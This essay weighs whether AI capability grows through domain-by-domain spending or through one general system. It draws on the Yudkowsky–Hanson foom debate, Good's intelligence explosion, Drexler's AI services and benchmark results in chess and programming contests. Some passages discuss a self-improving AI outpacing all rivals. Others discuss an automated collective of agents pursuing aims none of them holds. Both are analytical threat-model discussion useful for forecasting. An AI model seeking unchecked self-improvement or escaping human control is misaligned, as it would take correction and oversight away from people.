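# Does AI progress come from spending domain by domain or from one general superintelligence?

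## What are the two pictures, and what does each predict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, prove theorems and summarise contracts, and they do some kinds of work far better than others. Many researchers expect them to keep improving until they change most of what people do for a living, but there is less agreement on how that would happen. In the general-system picture, one broadly capable AI system arrives, and its ability in particular fields follows from its general ability. In the domain-by-domain picture, companies develop AI ability in each field by spending on computing power, data and labour for that field. A field, or *domain*, can be as wide as drug discovery or as narrow as competition mathematics.

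If ability comes from one general system, a company whose AI is very good at programming could soon have AI that is very good at chemistry and military planning, and outsiders might get little warning. If companies have to pay for each domain separately, each field changes on its own schedule, and the spending gives outsiders some warning of what is coming.

### How a model acquires an ability

Today's leading systems are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of building one, the model learns to predict text and other data by working through trillions of words or word fragments. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, the model gets a task and a set of actions it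 may take, and a grader, usually automatic, scores its attempt. Training then uses the scores to adjust the weights so that successful strategies become more likely. In one of their examples, the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A practice setting like this, with its tasks and grader, is called an RL environment.

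The method suits verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results someone can check easily and reliably. Writing code that has to pass tests is verifiable, unlike writing a novel.

Training compute is the computation used to build a model, and inference compute is what the model uses each time it works on a problem. A model can also learn during a task from the documents and corrections it is given, without any change to its weights. Transfer occurs when training in one domain improves performance in another, for example if training a model on programming made it better at contract law.

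### The general-system picture

This picture ends in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that such a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) below superintelligence and define it as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks.

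The usual argument that ability is general starts with our own species. Evolution gave people no instinct for accountancy or rocketry, yet people learned both, while chimpanzees, with brains about a third the size, learned neither. Although the two subjects look nothing alike, they presumably rely on much of the same mental work, and a machine that did this work better would be better at both. Similarly, a new employee who has never seen the firm's booking software can use it by the end of the week without a course built for her. She reads the screen, tries things, asks a colleague and remembers the answer. A general system would learn tax law or pharmacology in the same way, only much faster.

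Many people add a claim about speed to this. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarizes their view in three steps: AI systems soon automate most of the work of building better AI; the resulting loop quickly yields systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task; and those systems transform the world shortly after they arrive. Williams accepts the direction but doubts the speed and scale. The scenario *AI 2027* puts about a year between the full automation of coding and systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". The sequence does not require anyone to buy practice material in medicine or law.

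### The domain-by-domain picture

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) quotes that forecast to reject it and makes the fullest argument for the rival picture. Its premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most work, AI companies have nothing for a model to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiation, for example, but few step-by-step records of what negotiators did. Programming is the main exception, because the text online is the work itself. Learning more from each example would not help a model with work that has no examples.

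Reed thinks the company could not simulate the missing experience, because researchers, human or automated, cannot tell whether a simulation is teaching the right thing without access to the real activity. He adds that some of the information does not exist until people act, such as what customers will pay for, which is known only once they choose. Ability outside software would therefore have to come from deployment, the use of AI in real businesses and institutions, which is slow and expensive. An AI that improved itself in a sealed data centre would raise its test scores and not much else. The essay's title alludes to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

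*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the AI podcast host Patel (2025), recounts a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her job had lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees but draws the opposite lesson, because another lab prepares its slides differently, next week's small task will be different, and training separately for each would cost more than it returned. Patel does expect AI that learns on the job as people do within a decade or two. So one person can hold the domain-by-domain picture about the present and something close to the general-system picture about the 2030s.

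There is also a case from psychology. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects experiments in which human skill does not transfer between tasks. In one, participants read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm the healthy tissue around it. The solution is again to converge from several sides, but only 3 of 15 participants found it when nobody told them the story was relevant. In a version where they were told to use the story, all of them found it. In another experiment, expert radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded drawing. Kilov concludes that human expertise is mostly a large stock of separate routines, and that a general AI might be an "archipelago of experts" built in the same way.

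This evidence is more about whether skills transfer than about whether intelligence is general. The radiologist's trained eye does not help with finding Waldo, but the radiologist could have learned law instead, and the argument from chimpanzees is about that capacity to learn. Learning law would still have taken years of separate study, though. Reed's argument is also weak on the capacity to learn, because it assumes that AI will not soon learn a new job from a handful of experiences, the way the employee learned the booking software. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is plausible, but Reed presents it as scepticism and does not demonstrate it.

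### Three questions that people run together

Separating three questions makes much of the dispute easier to follow. Will there be one system or many? Do gains in one domain carry over to others? Does each domain need its own spending?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone, which it calls patchwork AGI. Eric Drexler's proposal for modular AI services was a forerunner of this idea. In the paper's example of a financial report, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse the trends, while a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. Dividing the work this way makes economic sense because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses settle for cheaper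 ones that are good enough.

That is not a clear case of "many", because Tomašev and colleagues allow that the agents may all be copies of a single underlying model, and Genewein and colleagues would count millions of instances running in parallel as one superintelligence. Even a single model might count as many systems. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a forum post, sets out the hypothesis that any efficient general problem-solver is really many narrow ones combined. The number of systems depends a good deal on what one counts as a single system, and counting them does little to explain how any of them got its abilities.

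Spending on one general training run can improve a model in many domains without any carry-over between them, simply because the training text covered them all. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide sweep of the web, and generalisation began to appear. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that had not been in its training data in that form. That example suggests something beyond coverage, but a better score in chemistry after a larger pretraining run may only mean that there was more chemistry in the data.

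Even if gains carry over well from one domain to another, a company might still pay to teach its model to use a web browser, because teaching it once is cheaper than having every copy work it out again for every customer.

### The mixed picture

The practices of leading AI companies fit neither picture neatly. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought replicas of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to develop and train a single system, ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online. OpenAI may have wanted the agent to be reliable on the sites people use most, or it may have wanted enough variety for the agent to manage on any site. We can't tell from the purchases alone whether gains carry over to other sites, but we could find out by testing the agent on a site that nobody copied.

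In this mixed picture, a single general model improves through many separate purchases. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that’s good)*, a 2025 forum post, instead predicts that many limited models, each trained for a specific problem, will win the market. It describes training on a task's own data as proven and the transfer of general reasoning as a more tenuous hope. Even if that is right, a large company could still collect the data for all those problems and train one model on it.

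Amodei defends the purchases as a route to generality. He says Anthropic gathers many tasks "because we want to generalize", not to teach the model every skill, just as pretraining was not meant to show it every possible sentence. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also describes the industry as betting that millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce a general skill at making progress on open-ended problems. Patel regards the outcome as an open empirical question. Amodei is far more confident, and puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. His doubts about the technology itself concern tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, although he says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation to such tasks.

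The mixed picture covers a range of outcomes, which differ in how the cost of adding the next domain changes. If each purchase makes the next one cheaper or less necessary, the cost falls towards zero and the mixed picture becomes the general-system picture, though only after heavy spending. A level cost would mean that companies are buying progress one domain at a time and storing the results in a single model.

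### What each picture predicts

The pictures also differ on which domains AI should master early. If progress comes domain by domain, these should be the domains where AI can easily practice many times. Patel points out that this requires more than verifiable results. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but AI has improved more slowly at operating websites than at coding. One reason is that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem in identical sandboxes, whereas a real shop will detect and block a thousand automated customers. Patel calls domains that allow such repetition "grindable". Running a company and winning an election are not grindable at all, since each attempt takes months or years and nobody can reset the world and try again.

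| | General-system picture | Domain-by-domain picture | Mixed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of adding a new domain | Small: the system learns it while working | Substantial each time | Substantial at first, then falling |
| Performance on unfamiliar tasks | Strong nearly everywhere | Weak outside what the model has practised | Good near the training tasks, weaker further away |
| Order in which domains fall | Close together, once general ability is high enough | Verifiable, grindable and profitable domains first, others long after | The same early order, with narrowing gaps |
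| Role of deployment | A way to sell and apply ability that already exists | The main source of new ability | One source among several, feeding a shared model |
| Speed once AI research is automated | Superhuman in nearly all domains within months or a few years | Fast in software, otherwise at the pace of real-world use | Fast where AI can build its own practice settings, slower elsewhere |

Barber and Denain report that companies bought mathematics and coding tasks first and have since moved towards office work such as expense reports and spreadsheets. The early purchases fit all three columns of the table, because a company that believed in the general-system picture would also start with code, the skill that automated AI research needs most. The move to office work fits that picture less well. Patel observes that automating AI research doesn't require a model that makes good slides, and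 infers that the companies do not expect their models to generalise well. But they may simply want something to sell in the meantime. Lambert (2026) reports in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that many researchers think poorly of the environments they buy, but that the leading companies still see a clear return on the money.

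## Why did some expect one system and others many?

Both views are older than language models. Their supporters developed the main arguments between 1965 and 2019, reasoning mostly from evolution, economic history and software engineering because no AI system of the time was general enough to serve as evidence.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

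The conclusion follows only if each generation improves on the last by enough to keep the process going. If improvements get harder to find as the machines get better, the process may stall after a few good successors. The results of mathematical models of self-improvement depend largely on how much harder improvements become to find.

Good also defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Such a machine is superhuman in every domain before the explosion begins, so the argument cannot explain how it got that way. A program that was excellent at designing programs but useless at medicine could start the same loop, and the loop might only produce better designers of programs. The argument doesn't require a single machine either. If six companies built ultraintelligent machines in the same year, it would apply to all of them.

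### Yudkowsky's case for one winner

In an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect a single winner. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a jump in which one AI goes from unimpressive to far more capable than anything else within hours or weeks. Yudkowsky added that his argument would hold equally well if the jump took two years.

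The argument rests on a distinction between architecture, roughly the algorithms a mind uses to learn and reason, and content, which is what it knows. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture. He also used the comparison with chimpanzees. Nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, because it lacks the architecture to take in the content. Evolution got from early hominids to humans without taking hundreds of millions of extra years or making the brain enormously larger, so Yudkowsky inferred that better designs had not become harder to find, at least up to the human level.

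People have never been able to redesign their own brains, but an AI could rewrite its algorithms and then use the better ones to rewrite them again. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year receives a total of *y* = *mt* after *t* years, where *m* is the yearly payment. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on the amount already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky did not think such an equation could describe a real AI, but used the comparison to show that feedback changes the kind of growth. Small differences in the strength of the feedback can also have large effects. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more, and grows exponentially at 1.0006. Yudkowsky therefore expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode.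 It had fizzled out in Eurisko, a 1980s program that revised some of its own rules but eventually stopped making progress.

In this account, one project would win because the others could not catch up in time. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky observed that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and used little of what other projects had learned. He compared them to species, whose members share genes only with one another.

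The evidence from evolution is the weakest part of the argument. It suggests that improvements did not run out before the human level, but it doesn't show whether they continue beyond it. Yudkowsky replied that human thinking has visible flaws, so a designer could get well past us just by correcting them. Hanson was unpersuaded, since people can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

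### Hanson's case for many contributors

Hanson looked for a small team that had outpaced the rest of the world by using its tools to improve those tools. The closest case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team had not become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

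He thought minds were like this too, and compared them to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, although nobody understands that organization deeply. A city works well by getting many details right, so we don't expect someone to discover a theory of cities and build a rival that takes over the world.

Hanson also defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from writing Eurisko, an earlier program, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson expected that, if Lenat was right, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc knew nothing about the real world, and proposed testing this by replacing all the English names in it with random strings and seeing what it could still do.

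The rest of Hanson's case came from economic history. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but Hanson attributed about half of the spread of farming to farmers taking new territory and half to neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from its early start in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Hanson thought the advantage of first movers had shrunk mainly because information leaked. Trade also reduces that advantage, because a leading firm that buys from others shares its gains with them. He never ruled out a local explosion. He thought the chance was small but that somebody should be working on it.

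Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described anything much like a language model. In a forum discussion, *yudkowsky vs hanson on foom whose predictions were better*, one commenter takes Hanson's view to imply that deep learning could not work, because every skill would need its own engineering. Hanson was more tentative than that, and told Yudkowsky that nobody knew which weak abilities would lead to stronger ones. Still, he had admired a project that entered knowledge by hand. A general learning method with a great deal of computing power succeeded instead, which is a point in Yudkowsky's favor.

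However, the method needs trillions of words to learn from, written by millions of people. Genewein and colleagues also attribute the rising efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many small changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This fits Hanson's view. The trading he expected fits less well, since an AI company could gather much of the world's writing from the internet without exchanging anything with a rival. The present competition between companies does not refute foom, because Yudkowsky placed the jump after an AI becomes able to sustain its own improvement.

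### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that AI would speed up AI research, perhaps enormously, but denied that this required a single self-improving agent. He argued that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The feedback loop Good described would then run across a whole industry of tools that help to build other tools, without any system redesigning itself.

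Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. Suppose a port wants a system to schedule its cranes. One service interprets the managers' request, others design, build and test a scheduler, and another monitors it in use and supplies the results for developing the next version. The finished scheduler doesn't need to be able to build AI. The collection as a whole is general because it can develop whatever the next customer wants, including new services, but no single component has to be a general agent.

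Drexler's proposal depends on separating learning from competence. A perfectly general learning algorithm could learn crane scheduling, but somebody would still have to supply the time, data and computation. To that extent, his view fits the domain-by-domain picture. But as the development services improve, the cost of adding a service could fall until customers could get nearly everything expected of one general system from many systems.

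The first step is a hypothesis, as Drexler says, and it may fail for tasks that nobody can break into parts. He expected fundamental innovations in AI to depend on human insight for some time.

The main objection is that integrated agents may outcompete separate tools. If the port's delays come from late lorries, which the crane scheduler cannot see, somebody using separate services has to notice the problem, order a second service and connect it to the first. An agent in charge of the whole port could find the cause and change the lorry bookings the same afternoon. Its developers could also train it on the final result, the number of containers that leave on time, and it might learn skills that nobody had thought to specify. Ports that used such an agent would take business from ports that kept people at every connection between services, even if the separate services were safer and easier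 to understand.

Drexler has since restated the argument in shorter pieces. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* grants that powerful agents are possible, but argues that they add surprisingly little value because other ways of organizing intelligence are equally capable and easier to manage. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes one, modelled on how institutions run large projects. Several AI models draft competing plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialized systems carry out tasks with fixed limits, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. At the port, a monitor would be responsible for noticing the lorries. This answers the objection in principle, but whether it does so in practice depends on how much time and money the coordination takes, and on whether customers will pay for it when an agent seems to work.

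### One model, many copies

General-purpose AI has not so far become a single system. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) lists current general-purpose models, including four that four different companies released in February and March 2026. Each company also runs many copies of its model. One copy may be reading a hospital's files while another drafts a contract, each without information about what the other is doing.

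*Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats this as support for Drexler because people combine models, copy them across machines and use them in thousands of roles, making the state of the art "a pool of resources, not a creature". The description is fair, but the pool is less varied than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues note that specialization in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, with one general model given different instructions for each role. The gains often come from agents working in parallel. Drexler's argument allows services to share one general model, as they often do today, but does not require it.

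People disagree about whether AI systems will ever need to specialize more deeply. Those who doubt it argue that humans specialize because of limits that AI may not share. A lawyer cannot copy her training into a doctor's head, and she cannot use her brain for medicine while she is using it for law. A model that learned contract law could, in principle, send the change in its weights to every other copy in moments. If so, much of what Hanson and Drexler borrowed from economics would not apply to AI, because markets and professions exist to coordinate minds that cannot merge.

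The case for specialization is that a model needs the right context for each job, and its working memory cannot hold every context at once. Developers could train the knowledge for each job into the weights instead, but continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, is still unsolved, and new training can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Some knowledge is also private, and a company will not want its internal documents shared with the copy a competitor uses.

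Whether AI progress comes domain by domain depends largely on how much a model must learn for each job. People often take between six months and three years to become competent in a new job, but they spend part of that time learning skills common to the whole profession, which a general model may already have. If the rest is mostly knowing who the clients are and what they want, a copy of the model can read it in an afternoon. A hospital's copy would then differ from a law firm's without anyone having paid to train it for medicine. If the rest takes thousands of practice attempts, specialization becomes expensive, which supports the domain-by-domain view even when every copy starts from the same model.

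### Reasons to want many

Singer and Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, think AI may well surpass people intellectually, but they expect the deepest discoveries to come from diverse teams of AI agents. They think developers and their benchmarks focus too much on single models.

One of their reasons is that a varied group searches more broadly. They rely on a mathematical result by Hong and Page (2004), in which a varied group of problem-solvers can be expected to outperform a group of the best individuals on a sufficiently hard problem. Each solver has its own rules of thumb and gets stuck somewhere, and a solver with different rules can carry on from there. They also give the example of James Watson and Francis Crick, who used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data to build their model of DNA's structure.

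Variety also keeps people working on unpopular ideas. For decades doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and by the 1980s there was decisive evidence for bacteria. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a more uniform community might have dropped the idea. They add that any one investigator finds it hard to be both careful and inventive, but a group can have some members who are careful and others who are inventive.

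These are good reasons to want different approaches, but they do not show that the approaches must come from different models. The mathematical result requires solvers that get stuck in different places, and copies of one model may well get stuck in the same place. Singer and Garzino Demo think current multi-agent systems fall short of the diversity they have in mind. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much similar language models can gain from working together when they are given different instructions. If different instructions are enough, a single company can get the diversity it needs from one model. If the models need different training, it matters that rival companies exist, and thousands of agents on one problem, as in OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, may help less than their number suggests.

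### Superintelligence in several steps

Genewein and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind in June 2026, allow for most of these positions. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, models and data; new kinds of algorithm; large groups of cooperating agents; and AI that improves AI. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. They suggest that AI may bring a series of large changes as it speeds up work across many areas of science and technology, rather than one great step when it reaches human level. They do not rule out an explosion of the kind Good described, but they point out that growth in finite systems typically slows long before it approaches infinity.

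In their third route, a collective of agents could itself be a superintelligence. A fully automated corporation might pursue aims that none of its agents has individually, and solve problems beyond any one of them. The collective could be organized as a market, with prices and auctions directing the work, or have strong central control. Human organizations need layers of management partly because people exchange information slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues are less interested in which form prevails than in where each arises. They also find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence.

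Division of labour could also lead to further specialization, because a group can use the effort it saves to support more specialists. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with the right books. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this will matter much for AI, because today's agents specialize little.

The collective route best fits both pictures, since it can be superhuman overall and still consist of many limited parts. But copying a system only multiplies the abilities it already has. A million copies of a model that has never dealt with a port will tend to make the same mistakes about ports, and Reed's argument about practice applies to every copy.

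## Have general systems overtaken specialised ones?

Researchers have built specialised and general systems for the same tasks for decades, so there is a record to check the two pictures against. In that record, "general" can describe either a method or a model. A general method is a way of searching or learning that works on many problems, although it may need a new run for each one. A general model is a single trained system that handles many problems as it stands. The general-system picture requires a general model. A general method is compatible with either picture, because a company could apply it in a hundred domains and still pay for a separate training run in each.

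### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a general method with chess knowledge. It searched ahead through possible moves and replies, and scored positions with a formula that its developers wrote by hand, called an evaluation function. Chess programs improved along these lines for another two decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, then the champion program, which gave points for pawn structure, king safety, pairs of bishops and much else. Most of the work that went into these scoring rules could not be reused for any other game.

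DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied much more on learning. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that it still started from records of human games and used some handcrafted Go features. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither and was stronger. AlphaZero then used a more generic version of the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It begins by playing random moves against itself. A neural network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win, and its predictions guide the search in later games.

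AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, starting with only the rules of chess, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against it. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The four hours somewhat understate the computing involved, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that played chess could not play Go. AlphaZero was therefore a general method that DeepMind paid to apply one domain at a time, though each new domain now took a day or less of computing instead of decades of expert work.

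*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that was not given the rules either. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions to plan. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. The method was very general, but it still needed a lot of practice. Even a version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames of play for each Atari game.

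### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a general conclusion from cases like these. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a domain into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which can use much more computation. Researchers overlook this, in his view, because their computing power changes little during one project but grows enormously over a slightly longer period.

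Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In a 1970s competition, teams that used statistics and more computation beat teams that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but have since replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

Deep Blue is a less clear example. Sutton counts it as a victory for massive search over human knowledge, yet people had put plenty of chess knowledge into its evaluation function. It still used less than many chess researchers of the time wanted, because they hoped to reproduce how people understand the game. AlphaZero later used even less, and Stockfish has since replaced its handcrafted evaluation with a neural network. All four of the essay's cases are successes, and it would be more convincing if it also considered general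 methods that failed despite a lot of computation.

Sutton's lesson is about what people should build into a system and has little to do with how many jobs one system should do. The winning chess program did not recognise speech, for example. If a company trains one model on protein structures and another on radio signals, with hardly any hand-written rules in either, it has followed Sutton's advice and still has two specialised models. The lesson does imply that money spent on expert rules is poorly spent in the long run, but a company may still have to buy data and computing power for each domain.

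### Language and finance

Software for language used to be about as specialised as software for chess. A bank might have had one program to translate letters, another to sort complaints by topic and a third to pick out company names in the news, each with its own training data. Large language models have replaced much of this software, because one general model can do all three jobs from written instructions. This supports the general-system picture more directly than AlphaZero does.

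One attempt to resist the trend came in March 2023, when the financial data company Bloomberg presented a language model with 50 billion weights, trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) tested whether high-quality financial data would produce better results on financial tasks. The data helped, at least in comparison with the open general models of the time. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), BloombergGPT beat all three models it was compared with on financial tasks, including BLOOM, which had 176 billion weights, without losing its general abilities.

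OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Early evidence only partly supported the common claim that a general model made BloombergGPT obsolete within weeks. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had outperformed models with task-specific training in some studies and failed in others. All these models are now long out of date, but the case is still a warning to anyone planning a specialised model, which will have to compete with the general models that exist when it is finished.

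### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the cleanest test inside one company. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers. It then used extra reinforcement learning on programming problems to make o1-ioi, a specialised version for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. o1-ioi also followed a strategy that people had designed for the contest, in which it divided each problem into its separately scored parts, generated 10,000 programs for each part, grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to decide which programs to submit.

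OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without that strategy. It generated about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. A gold medal required about 360 of the 600 points.

| System | How it chose its submissions | Submissions allowed per problem | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
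| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

Specialisation did improve results at the time. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. But the next general model, o3, reached 2724, beating the specialised system by about as much as specialisation had improved o1. It had also learned part of the strategy in training. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two sets of outputs.

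The comparison is uneven because o3 had much more training compute. It is good evidence that a strategy written by hand for one contest can lose its value within months. It is weaker evidence against training on a domain, since o3 gained its advantage through more reinforcement learning, which suits programming problems well.

General models have since gone much further. OpenAI trained no special model for the 2025 IOI, and its system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, one of the hardest contests for adults, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system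 as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of added software that lets it use more computation.

Specialised systems are still competitive, though. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA further trained general models on contest problems from a collection of 22,000 they had assembled. They adapted one system for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics and ran it under the contestants' time and submission limits, though not as an official entrant. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

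Specialised training raised their smaller model's score on the 2025 problems from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent of the available points, with a single attempt at each problem. That put it just ahead of a general model from the same family with 18 times as many weights, which scored 45.5 per cent. Similar but lighter training raised the larger model only to 50.7 per cent. GLM 5.2, a general model that had none of this training, scored 66 per cent.

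Specialising helped the weaker model most, which had more to gain. It also depended on general models throughout. Ficek and colleagues started from two general models and trained them on worked solutions written by a third, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher on single attempts than either of the models trained on its solutions. A specialist that beats a general model may therefore get some of its ability from other general models.

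### The mathematical olympiad

AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad made the same shift from specialised to general in a single year. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems built for mathematics. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that makes deductions in geometry. In 2025 Google reached gold with Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model. The Express Tribune reports that it worked entirely in ordinary language and kept to the students' limit of four and a half hours.

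OpenAI also reached gold that year, solving five of the six problems. Its researcher Alexander Wei said the company did this "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in the use of inference compute (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same model was later the strongest part of OpenAI's system at the 2025 programming olympiad.

That is impressive generality, but a general-purpose model can still have had far more practice at proofs and programs than at anything else. Barber and Denain found that mathematics and code were the first tasks that AI companies bought for reinforcement learning. A model's success in both contests is what we would expect if the general-system picture were right, but also if a company had paid for both skills and put them in one model.

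### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems are still ahead in chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that programs like Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. OpenAI and Google have newer models, but the gap is striking for models as recent as these two.

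Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, QUEEN, reached 2697 with roughly a thousandth as many weights as the leading models. It combines a chess network that already played at a nearly superhuman level with a small language model trained to read the network's internal representation of the board. They first trained it to answer questions such as which pieces could give check, and then to explain its choice of move. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model, wrote the first example explanations.

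Few activities are easier to verify and repeat than chess, so an AI company could presumably train a general model to play much better. Probably none has thought it worth the money, since strong chess programs are free. If so, chess counts against the strongest form of the general-system picture, because a model can write difficult software and still play chess only as well as a good amateur when nobody has paid to improve its play.

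A general model that plays a game badly could still catch up by writing a specialised program to play it. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave leading models one hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra did best, but its programs won only 7 per cent of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs. This may underestimate the model, because an hour is a short time for the task. If general models become good at such work, one system could supply specialised programs for many domains, much as Drexler imagined for his AI services.

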